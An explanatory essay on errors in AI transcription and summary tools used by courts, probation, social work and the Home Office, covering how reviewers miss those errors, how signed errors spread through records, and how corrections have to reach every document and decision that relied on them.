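A first draft has limits as evidence. For example, a remark missing from the draft will probably be missing from the report too, so a lawyer needs the footage to find it. Police work has an advantage over social work in this respect, because the officer's camera has usually made a recording for other reasons and the law requires the agency to identify it.

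### Disputes that a recording settled

In *U.S. v. Smith*, a federal case in Michigan, prosecutors gave the court an AI transcript of the defendant's police interview after his arrest. In the transcript, Smith says "But I need to have an attorney here". *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) reports that Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard "Do I need to have an attorney here?" American police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, but they can continue if he only asks whether he needs one.

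The software got only one word in eight wrong in that sentence. The error worked in Smith's favour, so the correction hurt him. Nobody had reviewed the transcript. The court noted that no court reporter had verified the text, which prosecutors provided only to help people follow the audio. The case is therefore better evidence of the value of recordings than of how well sign-off works. The judge could settle the question by listening to the audio, and wasn't misled by having read the wrong word first. A family court can't check the audio once a council has deleted it.

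According to Hilborne, Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE thinks it "unrealistic" to expect vendors to change their tools' design on their own initiative. But courts can set the terms for tools they buy. Ireland's Courts Service is introducing an AI transcript mainly as an index, so that a judge can find an exchange in a five-hour hearing and play the recording. The service will tell users not to rely on the text without checking it against the audio. This instruction is far more realistic here than for a home visit, because the user needs to hear only the passage she was looking for.

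*Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (TheStory.ie, 2026) reports that tests of the system found 585 errors in more than 30,000 words. The Courts Service gives the error rate as 2.2%, but those counts put it below 2%. Poor audio caused far more problems than regional accents did.

In England, a parliamentary question in January 2026 asked how people would identify, challenge and correct errors in AI transcripts of criminal proceedings. The justice minister, Sackman (2026), replied in *Criminal Proceedings* that tests in the immigration and asylum tribunal had shown strong accuracy. In another answer (Parallel Parliament, *Criminal Proceedings*), the government accepts that wider use would require human review and a decision on the "evidential status" of AI transcripts. That decision matters because a transcript that counts only as an aid to the recording can't override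 it, as was the case with Smith's transcript.

### Justice Transcribe in probation

The Ministry of Justice built an AI transcription tool, Justice Transcribe, and gave it to all probation officers in England and Wales in February and March 2026. By 14 September, they had used it to summarise more than 1.5 million meetings, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. Officers use the records to decide how closely to supervise somebody and what to tell a court, so the records affect people's liberty and family life.

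The published figures are mostly about time.

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 75% less note-taking time | Early results from the pilot |
| 50% less note-taking time | Results reported by mid-2026 |
| 4.5 out of 5 | Staff ratings of usability and effectiveness in the pilot |
| 200,000 hours saved by July 2026 | 1.2 million meetings multiplied by an assumed ten minutes |
| 450,000 hours a year | An estimate of possible savings in a National Audit Office case study |

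The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) calls the total of 200,000 hours illustrative and warns that it doesn't account for differences in meetings, in how officers use the tool or in the quality of the summaries. The release counts meetings but not errors, corrections or complaints. It also doesn't state whether the ten minutes already account for the time an officer spends checking the draft.

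The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, published its case study in October 2026. The estimate of 450,000 hours would require 2.7 million meetings a year at ten minutes each. That is slightly above the pace officers reached over the summer, so the estimate may rest on a similar assumption. Staff reported better and quicker records, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*, and the lessons for other public bodies include testing tools before wider use and involving frontline staff.

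The case study's headlines contain little about checking. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* sets out five steps, from identifying opportunities to making changes part of normal operations, but none is specifically about reviewing drafts. A probation manager could follow all five and still not know what share of errors officers catch.

McClory-Tiarks and her co-authors, writing for the probation inspectorate, are more cautious. They argue that careful checking could increase an officer's workload, and that taking notes by hand may help officers build relationships. They also say it is unclear whether the officer, the service or the developer should answer for harm.

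Even if only one signed summary in 1,000 contained a serious error, officers would have put about 1,500 such errors into the records by September. That rate is hypothetical, since nobody has published a real one, but it shows why the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring. The UK government has announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe can meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts. The probation service could set an accuracy standard for meeting notes too, though it needn't be identical because notes and transcripts have different purposes.

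### Why invented citations are easier to punish

Courts have been much quicker to punish lawyers who file invented AI citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer signed a brief that a colleague had researched with ChatGPT, and the judge fined both of them and their firm $5,000. By June 2026, a tracker that Patrice cites listed over 1,600 cases with AI errors. Prosecutors make these errors too. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a California appeals court has appointed a judge to investigate AI errors in four of the county's criminal cases. The signer is easy to hold responsible because anyone can look up a citation in minutes, whereas checking what a boy said in a kitchen requires a recording, which may not exist.

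Reviewers can miss errors that are easy to check. Tasmania's parole board imposed conditions barring Susan Neill-Fraser, who is on parole for murder, from claiming in the media that she is innocent. It relied partly on a document in which its secretary cited cases that did not exist, probably because AI had invented them. One search of a legal database could have exposed the error. Neill-Fraser bore the consequences, since a breach could have sent her back to prison for seven years. The state conceded in September 2026 that the conditions were invalid, 21 months after the board first imposed them, as SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026) recounts.

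### Which errors become public

People discovered each of these errors because they had independent evidence and a reason to look at it. The London man knew his own health, Judge Berg had the recording, and Neill-Fraser had lawyers. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to which errors are most common.

In the earlier example, a reviewer leaves 10 fabrications and 110 omissions in the records. Suppose one in five of the fabrications is eventually discovered because the person it describes complains, but only one in 100 of the omissions is discovered. The public would hear of two fabrications and about one omission. Newspapers would reasonably conclude that most AI transcription errors are fabrications, although the records contained eleven times as many omissions.

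Nobody can calculate an error rate from such cases, because the number of unnoticed errors is unknown. A service may have many known errors simply because it looks for them or lets people read their files.

### How a signed error spreads

Once a professional has signed a note, a later note may copy it, a referral may summarise it, and orders, billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may draw on it (Sorin and Klang, 2026, *AI Scribe Safety*). A wrong dose can pass into the next medication list. If an AI scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that anyone discussed it. If it leaves out the reason for a treatment, a later doctor may continue the treatment without knowing why.

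Sorin and Klang, two radiologists, make their argument in a letter and do not measure how often errors spread this way. They point out that copying and pasting spread errors through electronic records long before AI scribes existed. They want researchers to follow errors from the conversation, through the draft and signed note, to everything that reuses the note, and to find out whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care.

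Copying also makes an error look better supported. Suppose the false statement that the teenage son has thought about suicide passes from the visit note into an assessment, a referral and a court statement. A reader may take the four documents for independent sources, when they all depend on one faulty draft. An AI tool that summarises the file may also give the statement more prominence because of the repetition.

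When the social worker finds the mistake, correcting her own note is only the start.

| Where the false statement is | What a correction involves |
|---|---|
| The visit note | The social worker corrects it and records when and why |
| The council's assessment | Its author removes the statement and reconsiders the conclusions |
| The referral to a mental health team | The council tells the team, which corrects its own records |
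| The statement to the family court | The council's lawyers tell the court and the other parties |
| An AI summary of the file | Somebody produces a new one from the corrected documents |

If each of these corrections had a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all five happening would be 59%. Data protection law helps somewhat, because the council must tell every recipient of the data about a correction unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But the council needs a list of those recipients, and it may not know who copied the statement from them.

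Searching for the erroneous sentence will find exact copies but may miss a summary that paraphrases it. An omission is harder to trace because there is no sentence to search for. Someone has to read the later documents and work out which conclusions would have been different if the author had known about the missing remark.

The Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that claimants can correct the transcript of their interview but never see the summary. A claimant who corrects a date in the transcript therefore cannot tell whether the summary has the right one. The Home Office checked 203 summaries, and 45 of them (22%) failed. It has not published its marking form, so a failure could be anything from a missing reference to a false account of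 why somebody fled.

A correction also has to reach whoever made a decision based on the error. If a court has placed the son elsewhere partly because of the false statement, deleting the statement from every file will not reverse that decision. The court has to know that the statement was there and was wrong, so that the judge can consider whether the other evidence was enough. The council should therefore mark the old entry as an error and keep it visible rather than replace it.
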